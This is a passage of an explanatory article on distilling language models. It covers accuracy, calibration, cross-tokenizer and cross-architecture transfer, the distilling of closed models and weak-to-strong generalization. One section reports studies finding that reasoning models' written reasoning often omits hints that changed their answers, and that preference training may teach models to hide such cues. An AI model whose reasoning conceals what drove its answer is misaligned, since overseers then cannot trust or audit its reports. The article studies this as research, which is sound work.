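| LiveBench reasoning | 42.7 | 73.3 | 89.3 | 66% |
| SuperGPQA | 31.2 | 48.1 | 60.3 | 58% |
| SimpleQA | 5.3 | 7.3 | 29.7 | 8% |
| FreshQA | 35.2 | 36.3 | 53.5 | 6% |

The undistilled model here is Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, but DeepSeek trained the student from the plain base model. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared R1's students with the base models. Its second test, TriviaQA, has easier trivia questions.

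| Model | SimpleQA before | SimpleQA after | TriviaQA before | TriviaQA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama student, 8B | 7.2 | 3.9 | 63.2 | 47.2 |
| Qwen student, 14B | 5.1 | 5.2 | 64.3 | 58.6 |
| Qwen student, 32B | 9.7 | 7.4 | 64.1 | 63.0 |
| Llama student, 70B | 21.9 | 16.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 |

R1 scored 28.5 and 79.0 on the two knowledge tests. Every student averaged lower on them than the model it started from, and the smallest student's average fell the most.

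Limited storage is part of the explanation. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on invented facts and estimated that a thoroughly trained model holds about two bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, R1 could hold about 1.3 trillion bits, its 32B student 64 billion and its 1.5B student 3 billion. No training method could fit everything R1 might know into the students.

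A procedure takes up far less of the student's capacity than facts do, relative to how much it helps. The habit of checking a result applies to thousands of problems and recurs throughout R1's traces, so the student gets a lot of practice at it. A musician's date of birth answers one question, and the student can learn it only if the training data mentions it. DeepSeek's samples were mostly mathematics and code, so they probably contained few such facts.

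Distillation doesn't change the number of parameters, so a lack of storage can't explain why students lose facts that their base models knew. Some of those facts may still be in the model. Yao and colleagues found that in 18% of its wrong TriviaQA answers, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student kept returning to the same flawed idea, sometimes until it ran out of room to answer, compared with 6% for a model trained with both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) also reports more false answers from models trained on R1's traces, and attributes most of the errors it examined to faulty reasoning steps. Long reasoning helps with a hard calculation, but when a question only requires recall, it gives a small model more chances to reason its way to a wrong answer.

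### Confidence

A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it states a confidence of 70%. To measure calibration error, researchers group a model's answers by stated confidence, take the difference between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and average those differences. A perfectly calibrated model has an error of zero. Zeng and colleagues measured this error for the same three models.

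| Test | Undistilled | Student | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| SimpleQA | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| FreshQA | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.30 |

Distillation improved calibration on reasoning problems, largely because the student's accuracy rose closer to its confidence. Calibration on factual questions got slightly worse, although R1 itself was much better calibrated on them than either smaller model.

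The student also rarely declined to answer. Over the two factual tests, the undistilled Instruct model declined 2,492 questions and the student only 76. Its teacher, R1, declined 81, so the student had learned to answer about as often as R1 without gaining R1's knowledge. On the questions that the student answered and the Instruct model declined, the student was right only 3.7% of the time, so "I don't know" would nearly always have been a better answer. Some of the difference in how often the two models declined may come from the Instruct model's later training, which the student never had.

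*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion about factual questions, and the models it tested include the same 32B student. It used TriviaQA and another set of fairly ordinary questions, while SimpleQA consists of questions that GPT-4 had got wrong. Overconfidence does the most damage where a model is usually wrong, so the difference in questions may explain much of the disagreement. Yao and colleagues measured confidence as the share of ten attempts that gave the same answer. On TriviaQA, the 14B student's calibration error was 0.127, only slightly above its base model's 0.112.

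The form of the teacher's output also affects the student's calibration. In the earlier example, the teacher gave Canberra a probability of 0.87. A student that sees only the teacher's top choice gets "Canberra" every time and learns to be almost certain. Busbridge and colleagues found that students trained this way were well calibrated about what the teacher would choose, which does not mean they were well calibrated about what is true.

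On-policy methods have their own version of the problem. In self-distillation, one model serves as both teacher and student, and the teacher copy gets extra help such as a worked solution. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, point out that the teacher has good reason to be confident because it has the solution, while the student learns the same confidence but must work without it. They conclude that this training makes overconfidence worse, but their figures mostly show the reverse. On science questions, Qwen3-8B's average confidence rose from 0.90 to 0.97 while its accuracy rose from 31% to 49%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 59 points to 48.

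Confidence scores are still of little use if they are always at the top of the scale. After training on tool-use tasks, the student gave a correct answer strictly higher confidence than a wrong one in only 9% of comparisons, down from 40%. This measure fell in two of the four settings and rose in the other two.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy was to have the student attempt each problem several times, then train it to state its actual success rate as its confidence. On science questions, calibration error fell from 0.49 to 0.27 with no loss of accuracy. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) supports the idea behind this, since the students in its experiments adopted whatever pattern of confidence their training labels had, even on subjects outside the training data.

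### Variety over repeated attempts

Many developers sample several answers and keep the best one, which helps only if the answers differ. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Influence-Directed Distillation*, using teachers that were copies of their students improved through reinforcement learning on mathematics. The students learned on-policy, from scores for individual tokens in their own answers. The table shows the chance of at least one right answer in one attempt or in 16, averaged over four mathematics competitions.

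| Student and attempts | Before | Distilled | Teacher | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, one attempt | 19.6 | 41.0 | 42.2 | 95% |
| 4B, 16 attempts | 47.3 | 63.6 | 67.5 | 81% |
| 8B, one attempt | 23.3 | 46.4 | 47.6 | 95% |
| 8B, 16 attempts | 40.0 | 65.0 | 67.5 | 91% |

Yang and colleagues call this shortfall of two to four points a failure to distil diversity. That is a strong term, since the distilled students still solved far more problems in 16 attempts than they had before distillation. But a test with one attempt per problem would miss most of the shortfall.

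The student lost some variety where the teacher corrected it sharply, but most of the loss came from tokens on which the two models almost agreed. Each of those updates makes an already likely token slightly more likely, and there are so many of them that the effect adds up.

Yang and colleagues therefore shrink any update that would reduce variety. They multiply it by the difference between the two models' probabilities for the token, divided by the sum of those probabilities. If the teacher gives a token 0.90 and the student gives it 0.80, the update shrinks to 6% of its original size. With this change, the 4B student scored 68.4 over 16 attempts and the 8B student scored 70.0, both slightly above their teachers, and neither lost accuracy on single attempts.

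Image generators show the same weakness, often in a stronger form. *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models* (2026) compares students, which typically produce a picture in fewer steps, with their teachers. Every student beat its teacher when each made one picture per prompt. When the researchers kept the best of several pictures, the teacher overtook the student in 16 of 20 comparisons. The loss of variety isn't inevitable, since one student, trained to follow the teacher's path from noise to picture in fewer steps, stayed ahead on all four benchmarks.

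### Unfamiliar tasks

*Thinking Out Loud* also gives a rough idea of how far a student's new ability extends beyond its main training subject. The 32B student closed nearly all of the gap in competition mathematics, which dominated its training data, but only about two-thirds on logic puzzles and less on questions from 285 graduate fields. The 14B student closed less of the gap, with 62%, 40% and 37% respectively. Familiarity may not fully explain these differences, because the graduate questions also demand more knowledge. Lù and Reddy's web agent is a clearer example of the effect of familiarity, since it recovered less of its teacher's ability on unfamiliar business software than on the kinds of site it had trained on.

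Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on tool use and then tested it on chemistry. It scored 36.7%, compared with 49.1% after training on science questions and 31.0% without distillation, so about a third of the benefit carried over. Its calibration error was 0.60, no better than the undistilled model's 0.59. Using the student's measured success rate as the target for its confidence reduced the error to 0.36, even though the training still covered only tool use.

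### Does the reasoning show how the student got its answer?

A student of R1 learns to write text that looks like R1's reasoning, but that text may not reflect how the student arrives at its answer. Researchers usually test this by adding a hint to a question, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and looking at cases where the hint changes the model's answer. If the written reasoning never mentions the hint, it has left out something that affected the answer.

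In *Lie to Me* (2026), R1 acknowledged the hints that had swayed it in only 67% of cases on average across five kinds of hint, with rates ranging from 31% to 88%. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models distilled on R1's traces mentioned such cues more often than they had before distillation, though smaller models did so less often and the rate varied with the type of cue. The two studies used different hints, so their results don't show how much of R1's openness the students inherited.

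The second study also suggests why ordinary chat models mention cues less often. In its tests, GPT-4o preferred answers that hid a cue over answers that mentioned it in 65% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the model and the cue. A developer who trains a model on preferences like these may be teaching it to hide cues. Selecting traces only for correct answers doesn't reward hiding them.

Outright contradictions between reasoning and answer seem to be rare. Yao and colleagues found them in fewer than 2% of the 7B student's wrong answers. They also describe an example from the 32B student, in which the reasoning concludes with the jazz musician Freddie Keppard but the answer given is Fred Hager.

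The words in a trace have some effect on accuracy, since Hu and colleagues' student became less accurate when they banned its usual expressions of doubt. But not all of the words come from the teacher. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) traces their origins by comparing the probabilities that the teacher, the original student and the distilled student assign to each sentence the distilled student writes. Some sentences are typical of the teacher, some are typical of the original student, and others are about equally likely under all three models.

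Students also don't seem to copy how R1 distributes its effort. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) compares how long people take on different problems with how much reasoning models do. Distilled students matched the human times less well than their own base models did. The students' overall patterns had an average correlation of 0.32 with R1's, compared with 0.39 for the base models. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09), but there was no sign that training on R1's traces had brought the students closer to R1.

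## Can ability pass between different architectures, or out of a closed model, through text alone?

DeepSeek trained Qwen and Llama students on the same R1 traces, although the three model families split text into tokens differently. This works because a student receives each trace as plain text. The student's own tokenizer splits that text into tokens the student knows, and training proceeds as it would on any other document. The teacher's vocabulary, size and internal design don't matter. Abilities can pass between unrelated models this way, but most hidden traits do not.

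Matching probabilities is harder. One model may have a single token for "Canberra", while another builds the word from "Can" and "berra". Only the first model's list of probabilities has an entry for the whole word. After one token, the models have also reached different points in the sentence, so they are no longer predicting the same thing.

### Matching probabilities across vocabularies

*Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (2025) describes a way to distill between models with different tokenizers. Both models read the same passage, and the software splits it into chunks at the places where their token boundaries coincide. Multiplying the probabilities a model gives to the tokens in a chunk gives its probability for the whole chunk, and the student learns to match the teacher's chunk probabilities.

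Comparing full distributions would require a probability for every possible chunk, and there are infinitely many. The method therefore considers only two outcomes, this chunk or anything else. With KL divergence as the measure and a temperature of 1, the loss for one chunk is

Loss = p · log(p / q) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p) / (1 − q))

where p is the teacher's probability for the chunk and q is the student's. If the teacher gives "Can" a probability of 0.90 and then "berra" 0.95, its probability for the chunk is 0.86. A student that gives its single token "Canberra" 0.60 has a loss of 0.16.

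Tokens can reveal information about the text that follows, which complicates the comparison. A tokenizer with a token for "World" never splits that word into "Worl" and "d", so a model using it can learn that the letter after the token "Worl" isn't "d". A model with a different vocabulary may not have this information. To make the two probabilities comparable, the method multiplies each by the model's probability that a boundary, such as a space or line break, follows the chunk.

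The student still gets only one number per chunk, whereas a teacher with the same vocabulary would supply more than 100,000 per token. *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026) points out that one number doesn't show which other tokens deserve some probability. The student therefore doesn't get the teacher's ranking of wrong answers, which was the original reason for using soft labels.

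The table compares chunk matching with ordinary training on the same text. In the first two rows, the researchers gave a model a new tokenizer and used the original model as the teacher, and the scores are averages over seven general tests. In the last row, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model learned mathematics from a specialised 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and the scores are averages over two mathematics tests.

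| Student | Text only | Chunk matching | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B with Qwen's tokenizer | 51.6 | 55.1 | 58.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B with Qwen's tokenizer | 55.7 | 58.6 | 59.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B learning mathematics | 51.7 | 52.6 | 74.6 |

Chunk matching recovered at least half of what the models lost when they changed tokenizers. It helped much less when the student had to learn something new. Combining it with ordinary training raised the mathematics score to 53.3, but each score is uncertain by about 0.7 points, so even that gain could be due to chance. A developer who can get only text from a mathematics teacher model may therefore lose little by not having its chunk probabilities.

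Training on a teacher's full probability distributions may transfer more ability than training on its text alone. *TokAlign* (2025) gives one model the other's vocabulary, then matches their probabilities token by token. This worked significantly better than training on the teacher's text, and a student with 1 billion parameters performed comparably to an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model from the same family.

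Newer methods try to keep more of the distribution without changing the student's vocabulary. In *X-Token*, Sreenivas, Hanasoge and colleagues (2026) link each token in one vocabulary to similar tokens in the other. They found that some earlier methods suppressed important tokens just because the two vocabularies didn't share them. Their method had the best average accuracy in all four teacher–student pairings they tried, and adding teachers with complementary strengths raised it by another 1.3 points. *Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring Algorithms for Language Model Distillation* (2025) calculates exact probabilities for text under another model's tokenizer, if both tokenizers are of the most common type.

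### How many of the teacher's tokens matter?

Sampled text gives the student only one token at each position, but most of the alternatives it omits turn out to be unnecessary. In *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation*, Ghita and Desai (2026) distilled the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model into the 1.7-billion-parameter one on about 536,000 examples with reasoning traces. They kept only the teacher's most likely tokens at each position, rescaled their probabilities to sum to one, and trained the student to match them.

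The student scored 47.4 on MMLU-Pro with the full vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and 47.7 with only the teacher's top 15 tokens. Every setting in between gave nearly the same result, because the teacher's top 15 tokens held at least 99% of the probability at 93% of positions.

The student trained on 15 tokens matched the teacher's full distribution less closely than the one trained on all of them, but lower fidelity again didn't mean a lower score. Ghita and Desai needed only 116 gigabytes to store the teacher's top tokens for the whole training set, while the full distributions, at two bytes per number, would fill about 275 terabytes.

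But some rare tokens are essential. In early runs, students often failed to produce the marker that ends the reasoning and begins the answer, so Ghita and Desai added Qwen's two reasoning markers to the list at every position. Students in Nvidia's Nemotron family needed more of the distribution. They did well with 131 tokens, but with 26 or 13 they never ended their reasoning.

All the distilled 1.7B students scored lower on MMLU-Pro than the same model before distillation, which Ghita and Desai attribute to the training data. The experiment therefore shows that dropping unlikely tokens does no extra damage, but not how much a student can gain from the 15 most likely tokens. It also didn't test a single token per position, which would be closest to ordinary text. Text, then, mainly omits the few plausible alternatives at each step. Where OpenAI's interface returns probabilities for the 20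 most likely tokens, it would provide as many as the Qwen students needed.

### Students without full attention

Most of the teachers and students so far are transformers. A transformer's attention layers compare each new token with every earlier one and collect information from the relevant ones, so the total computation grows with the square of the text's length. The model also has to store data about every token it has read, so memory use grows with the length.

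Linear-attention models and state-space models, such as Mamba, replace this growing store with a memory of fixed size. Chen, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right*, write the general form as

Sₜ = Fₜ · Sₜ₋₁ + kₜᵀ · vₜ

and the model reads from the memory by calculating qₜ · Sₜ. Here Sₜ is the memory after token t, and Fₜ determines how much of the old memory survives. The vector vₜ is the new information, kₜ determines where it goes, and qₜ determines what the model looks up. All the information shares one table of numbers, so it becomes harder to retrieve one exact item as the text gets longer.

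Training such a model from scratch is expensive, so researchers instead convert good transformers that developers already have. In *RADLADS*, Goldstein, Alcaide and colleagues (2025) converted Qwen2.5 models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters. They copied each teacher, replaced the copy's attention layers with linear ones, and trained each new layer to produce the same output as the layer it replaced. They then trained the whole student to match the teacher's probabilities, and finally trained it on longer texts. The conversion took 350 to 700 million tokens, less than 0.005% of the number used to train the teachers, and cost under $2,000 for the largest model.

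On short tests, the students almost matched their teachers. The table shows results on harder tests for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, HumanEval contains short programming tasks, and RULER contains questions that require finding information in a long text.

| Test | Converted student | Teacher | Share of teacher's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 68.2 | 71.7 | 95% |
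| GSM8K | 61.4 | 85.9 | 71% |
| HumanEval | 50.0 | 79.9 | 63% |
| Minerva Math, answers up to 2,048 tokens | 27.6 | 59.9 | 46% |
| RULER, texts of 16,384 tokens | 16.5 | 69.7 | 24% |

The student also struggled to use its own reasoning. It couldn't look back reliably at its earlier steps, so it gained little from writing more of them. On Minerva Math, a set of competition problems, doubling the answer limit from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens raised the teacher's score from 41.4 to 59.9, but the student's only from 25.9 to 27.6.

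The same team also replaced the attention in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with Softpick, a variant that still attends to every earlier token. That student scored 85.7 on GSM8K, compared with 86.1 for its teacher, and matched it on HumanEval and Minerva Math. The losses in the table appear only when the student has a fixed-size memory, which suggests that the conversion process itself doesn't cause them.

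In *Attention to Mamba*, Moudgil, Huang and colleagues at Apple (2026) converted a 1-billion-parameter Pythia transformer into a Mamba model using 10 billion tokens. The student's perplexity (e raised to the power of the cross-entropy loss, so lower is better) was 14.01, close to the teacher's 13.86. But on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the student scored 32.7 and the teacher 42.1. In about 80% of Lambada passages, the missing word has already appeared in the text, so recalling earlier text helps. With texts of 16,000 tokens, the student produced 8.5 times as much text per second as the teacher on the same hardware, but it was slower than the teacher with texts of 1,000 tokens.

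A fixed-size memory has limited capacity, but these students may fail well before they reach that limit. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) reports that linear-attention models can learn to reproduce long passages accurately when trained on exactly that task. Standard training doesn't reliably teach this skill. Better training data may therefore restore some of the recall lost in conversion.

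The choice of test can also hide the loss. A common test places a sentence containing a "magic number" in a long text and asks the model to repeat the number. *Physics of Language Models* (2026), a later part of the series that includes Allen-Zhu and Li's storage estimate, explains that linear models look nearly flawless on this test because the sentence stands out from its surroundings. On BabiLong, a harder test, the best 8-billion-parameter linear model scored 44.8 and a transformer-based one scored 55.3. Neither model was distilled, so the difference comes from the architecture.

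The usual compromise is to keep some attention layers. Chen and colleagues kept a quarter of them when converting Qwen3 models. They tried replacing each layer in turn and kept the ones whose replacement hurt recall most relative to common-sense reasoning. The conversion took 2.3 billion tokens, and they report performance comparable to the original models. Hybrids can still have poor recall, though. In *Anchor* (2026), a converted Llama model that also kept a quarter of its attention lost 15.4 points on RULER as texts grew from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, while its teacher lost 6.6. Another converted hybrid, Lizard, lost 7.3, so the method of conversion matters as well as the share of attention.

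### Copied weights and learned outputs

These conversions need little training because the students start with most of their teachers' weights. They don't show that an unrelated model could learn a teacher's ability from a few hundred million tokens of the teacher's outputs.

Goldstein and colleagues tested part of this by starting the new layers from random weights instead of the teacher's attention weights. The student did consistently worse but still reasonably well. It had copied the teacher's layers that process each token separately, and the researchers take the result as a sign that factual knowledge sits mainly in those layers. When they skipped the stage that aligns each new layer with the one it replaces, the student did much worse, and longer training didn't fix it.

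They also trained a 7-billion-parameter student on the outputs of the 72-billion-parameter model. It scored 66.7 on MMLU, slightly below the 68.2 of the student that learned from the 7-billion-parameter model and far below the larger teacher's 83.4. In such a short training run, the student gained little of the larger teacher's extra knowledge.

Apple's student depended even less on its teacher's outputs. Moudgil and colleagues used the teacher only in the first stage, which aligned the new layers and took a tenth of the tokens. In the second stage, the student trained on ordinary web text with hard labels. When they tried distilling the transformer directly into a Mamba model without the staged start, perplexity stayed above 100.

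A student that learns only from outputs must get its general knowledge somewhere else. R1's Qwen and Llama students, all transformers like R1, had already acquired theirs in pretraining. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which combines Mamba layers with attention layers, learned from text written by a model with a different architecture. Its specialist for academic questions improved after training on DeepSeek-V4-Pro's worked solutions. Students that start from random weights need far more data. Busbridge and colleagues trained theirs on up to roughly 700 times as many tokens as Goldstein and colleagues used to convert an existing model.

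### Pretraining on synthetic text

Developers can also put a teacher's text into a student's pretraining, where the student acquires most of its knowledge. Microsoft's phi models made this approach well known. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar et al., 2023) introduced phi-1, a 1.3-billion-parameter programming model trained on about 6 billion tokens of carefully selected code and related web text and about 1 billion tokens of textbooks and exercises written by GPT-3.5. A short final round of training on the exercises raised its HumanEval score from 29% to 50.6%, which was unusually good for its size, so a small amount of text that closely resembled the test made a large difference.

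Later phi models used more synthetic text and covered more subjects. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin and colleagues, 2024) describes phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters. Synthetic data made up 40% of its pretraining mixture, and web pages rewritten by a model made up another 15%. Phi-4 was very strong in mathematics and science but scored 3.0 on SimpleQA, compared with 39.4 for GPT-4o, its main teacher. Part of that difference comes from later training that taught phi-4 to decline questions it would probably get wrong. But Abdin and colleagues found that models trained only on synthetic data did worse on knowledge tests and made up more facts. R1's students, which learned from reasoning traces, were also stronger on procedures than on facts.

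*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang et al., 2025) compared training-data mixtures across more than 1,000 models. Training only on model-rephrased web text was no faster than training on the original. A mixture of one-third rephrased text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster when data was plentiful. Textbook-style text alone gave notably worse results in many subjects. Teachers with more than about 8 billion parameters didn't necessarily write better training text, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from presenting existing information more clearly rather than from the teacher's own knowledge.

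### What closed models' answers can teach

Companies that sell access to reasoning models often hide the full reasoning trace and show a summary. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues (2026) tested how much a student can learn from the output that is still visible. They fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.2 on GSM8K and MATH problems with solutions from three commercial models. They trained another student on only the questions and final answers.

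| Training of Llama 3.2 3B | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 1.01 |
| Final answers only | 3.43 | 11.25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.75 | 12.09 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78 | 14.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57 | 16.33 |

The base model's 0.76% on GSM8K is a poor measure of what it knew, so the rise from that score does not show that the student learned arithmetic from almost nothing. Base models often fail to answer in the form that a test's scoring program requires, or keep writing after they have answered. Hu and colleagues saw a larger base model's score fall sharply when only the prompt changed. Meta reports that its instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 3B scores 77.7 on GSM8K and 48.0 on MATH, so a model of this size can do far better on both tests.

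The students trained only on final answers also learned how an answer should look, so comparing them with students trained on worked solutions should help to separate form from ability. On MATH, final answers alone raised the score by 10.2 points, which is between 67% and 92% of the total gain, depending on the commercial teacher. The worked solutions added one to five points.

On GSM8K, training on final answers alone raised the score by less than three points, so learning the answer format can't explain a rise of more than 50. But the student trained this way also learned to answer without any working, which makes a problem with several steps much harder. The students of the commercial models learned to write the steps out, and the base model may already have known how to do each one, so it is unclear how much of the gain was new ability. A good comparison would show the base model a few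 worked examples in its prompt, or train it on correct solutions that it had written itself. Either would teach the format and the habit of showing steps without a stronger teacher.

Allouah and colleagues also trained the Llama student on full traces from an open model, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1, which solved 87% of the GSM8K problems itself. The student scored 58.0% on GSM8K, three to six points higher than when it was trained on the commercial models' solutions. The difference gives a rough idea of what summaries leave out.

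| What the student saw | GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Final answers | 3% |
| Commercial models' solutions or summaries | 52–55% |
| A small open model's full traces | 58% |

A detailed trace from a modest teacher was thus no less useful than a shorter explanation from a much stronger one, at least on easy problems. The summaries may not explain the whole difference, because the teachers also differed, and a small student may find a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning easier to follow. Either way, hiding the trace removed only a small part of what this student could learn. A summary could lose much more on harder problems, where searching and backtracking matter more.

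### The dispute over American models

These technical limits matter in a political argument over distilling closed models. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms forbid training competing systems without permission. In January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI said it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of breaching its terms by collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to improve their own models.

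That is about twenty times the number of samples DeepSeek used to train R1's student models. But the total covers three companies, and it doesn't show how many exchanges became training data or how much they improved the models.

In the version of its R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek said it hadn't deliberately included text from OpenAI's models in the last stage of its base model's pretraining. It also said that the web pages it used contained many answers written by those models, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly.

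The best public evidence of how common the practice is comes from Reuters, which reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. According to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), which carried the report in November, distillation of American models has spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. The examples include

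- a November 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B
- an April 2025 paper by Alibaba researchers, who used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models
- a February 2026 paper by researchers from the same university and the delivery company Meituan, who used GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents and trained a smaller model on them.

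A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that a developer short of computing power can pay an American model's provider for one difficult answer and reuse it many times in training. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too heavily on distillation could discourage original work and leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

In July 2026, American officials told Chinese regulators in Chengdu that some of the activity could amount to intellectual property theft. According to an American official, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting on genuine theft, but made no firm commitment. In September, US authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Distillation itself isn't illegal. Chinese policy documents encourage it as a way to bring cheaper AI to manufacturers,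 but contain no instruction to use American models.

China's commerce ministry made the opposite accusation in July, saying that "many American artificial intelligence enterprises have distilled Chinese models" (CNA, *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*, 2026). The ministry named no companies in that sentence, but documented cases include Nvidia's training of a Nemotron specialist on DeepSeek's solutions.

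The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has achieved. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Several results support the second view. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to reason through reinforcement learning, without copying a teacher's traces, and OpenAI hid its reasoning models' full traces from customers. Even with 800,000 samples from R1, an open model, R1's students picked up little of its factual knowledge. The 3-billion-parameter Llama's results on MATH also suggest that a teacher's text helps little without a strong base model. Distillation from another company's model can't explain the results that DeepSeek and others got by merging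 specialists they had trained themselves, unless those specialists had learned from such a model.

The small number of examples in some of these projects doesn't show that the American output had little effect. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, 920 traces brought out a great deal of ability that the model already had. Developers can also use another company's model to grade answers or write practice problems, and these uses barely show up in a count of copied solutions. Reuters' documents show that Chinese developers use American models in many ways, but most of the named examples involve GPT-4o or older models and narrow tasks. The documents can't show how good the leading Chinese models would have been without that help. To measure this, a developer would have to train the same model twice, once with the American output and once without it.

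## Can a student surpass its teacher, and what happens over many generations?

A student surpasses its teacher when it is right more often on the questions where their answers differ. Some students in Apple's scaling experiments surpassed their teachers. A student can do this by averaging out the teacher's random errors, by starting with more ability than the teacher, or by receiving information that the teacher lacked.

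### Averaging out random errors

A student can surpass its teacher when the teacher's errors are random. Suppose a teacher labels 1,000 photographs of cats and gets a random 200 wrong. A student that can't memorise which ones were mislabelled will learn the most common label for pictures like these, and may then recognise every cat. But if the teacher calls all white cats rabbits, the student will learn that mistake. Random errors form no pattern for the student to learn, and Nagarajan and colleagues found that training tends to pick up strong patterns before weak ones.

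In *Born-Again Neural Networks* (2018), Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues trained students with the same architecture as their teachers on the same images, from a new random start. The students learned only from the teachers' probabilities. The table shows the percentage of errors on CIFAR-100, the set of photographs in 100 categories. For the last column, the researchers shuffled the teachers' probabilities among the wrong answers.

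| Size of both networks | Teacher | Student | Student, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 million parameters | 18.25 | 16.95 | 17.84 |
| 16 million | 17.69 | 16.69 | 17.43 |
| 22 million | 17.16 | 16.36 | 16.84 |
| 50 million | 16.87 | 16.00 | 16.34 |

The students' error rates were about one point lower on average. Shuffling cut the improvement to 0.4 points, so more than half of it depended on which wrong answers the teacher gave higher probabilities. This supports Hinton's explanation of soft labels, though the remaining 0.4 points must have another cause. On CIFAR-10, an easier dataset with ten categories, the gains were smaller and three of eight students did slightly worse than their teachers.

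Averaging is probably only part of the explanation. These teachers classified nearly all their training images correctly, so there were few outright mistakes to average out. The students may instead have smoothed over quirks in the teachers' probabilities caused by random initialization.

When Furlanello and colleagues let each student teach the next, the gains soon levelled off. The 16-million-parameter network's error fell from 17.69 to 16.62 and then 16.44, before rising to 16.72. Averaging the predictions of several generations helped more, lowering the error to between 15.4 and 15.7. But *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022) reports that an ensemble of successive generations does worse than an ensemble of networks trained separately. Separately trained networks probably share fewer mistakes, so averaging their predictions removes more mistakes.

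The method still works in some scientific models. In *Teacher-student training improves accuracy and efficiency of machine learning interatomic potentials* (2025), a student that predicts the forces between atoms made errors about 10% smaller than its same-sized teacher's. The student also trained on the correct values, and it surpassed the teacher only when the researchers changed the balance of its training targets during the run.

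### Students with more ability

In 2023, researchers at OpenAI trained large models on the labels of much smaller ones, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. As *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out, the procedure needs three models. A small model learns a task from correct labels and becomes the teacher. A large model learns from the small model's labels, and a second copy of the large model learns from the correct labels to show what it could have achieved. The measure of success is

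Performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (large model with correct labels − teacher)

This measure differs from the gap recovery rate used so far. Here, zero means the student has equalled its teacher, and a positive value means the student has surpassed it. If the teacher scores 60, the student 70 and a large model trained on correct labels 80, the result is 50%.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) reports that GPT-4, trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks between that weaker model and GPT-4 trained on correct labels. Adding a training term that encouraged GPT-4 to be confident in its own predictions raised this to nearly 80%. GPT-4 seems to have learned from the labels which task to do, and it could already do that task better than its teacher. It recovered much less of the gap when predicting which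 chatbot answers people prefer. No method worked in every setting, and the researchers called their methods proofs of concept.

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) presents a theory that the student's gain in accuracy roughly equals its misfit, which is how far its predictions are from the teacher's after training. If the teacher's average squared error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.10, the student's error should be about 0.20. Matching the teacher less closely therefore helps here, provided the student understands the task well enough to depart from the teacher's labels where they are wrong.

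### Checking the teacher's answers

A student can surpass its teacher by training only on the teacher's correct answers, even when most of the teacher's answers are wrong, provided a program can check them. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (Park, Bae and colleagues, 2026) tested this with teachers of 4 billion parameters and students of 8 billion. The tasks were AIME 2024, logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, and string manipulation. Students fine-tuned on the teachers' correct answers averaged 48.6%, compared with 44.0% for the teachers and 13.2% for the students before training.

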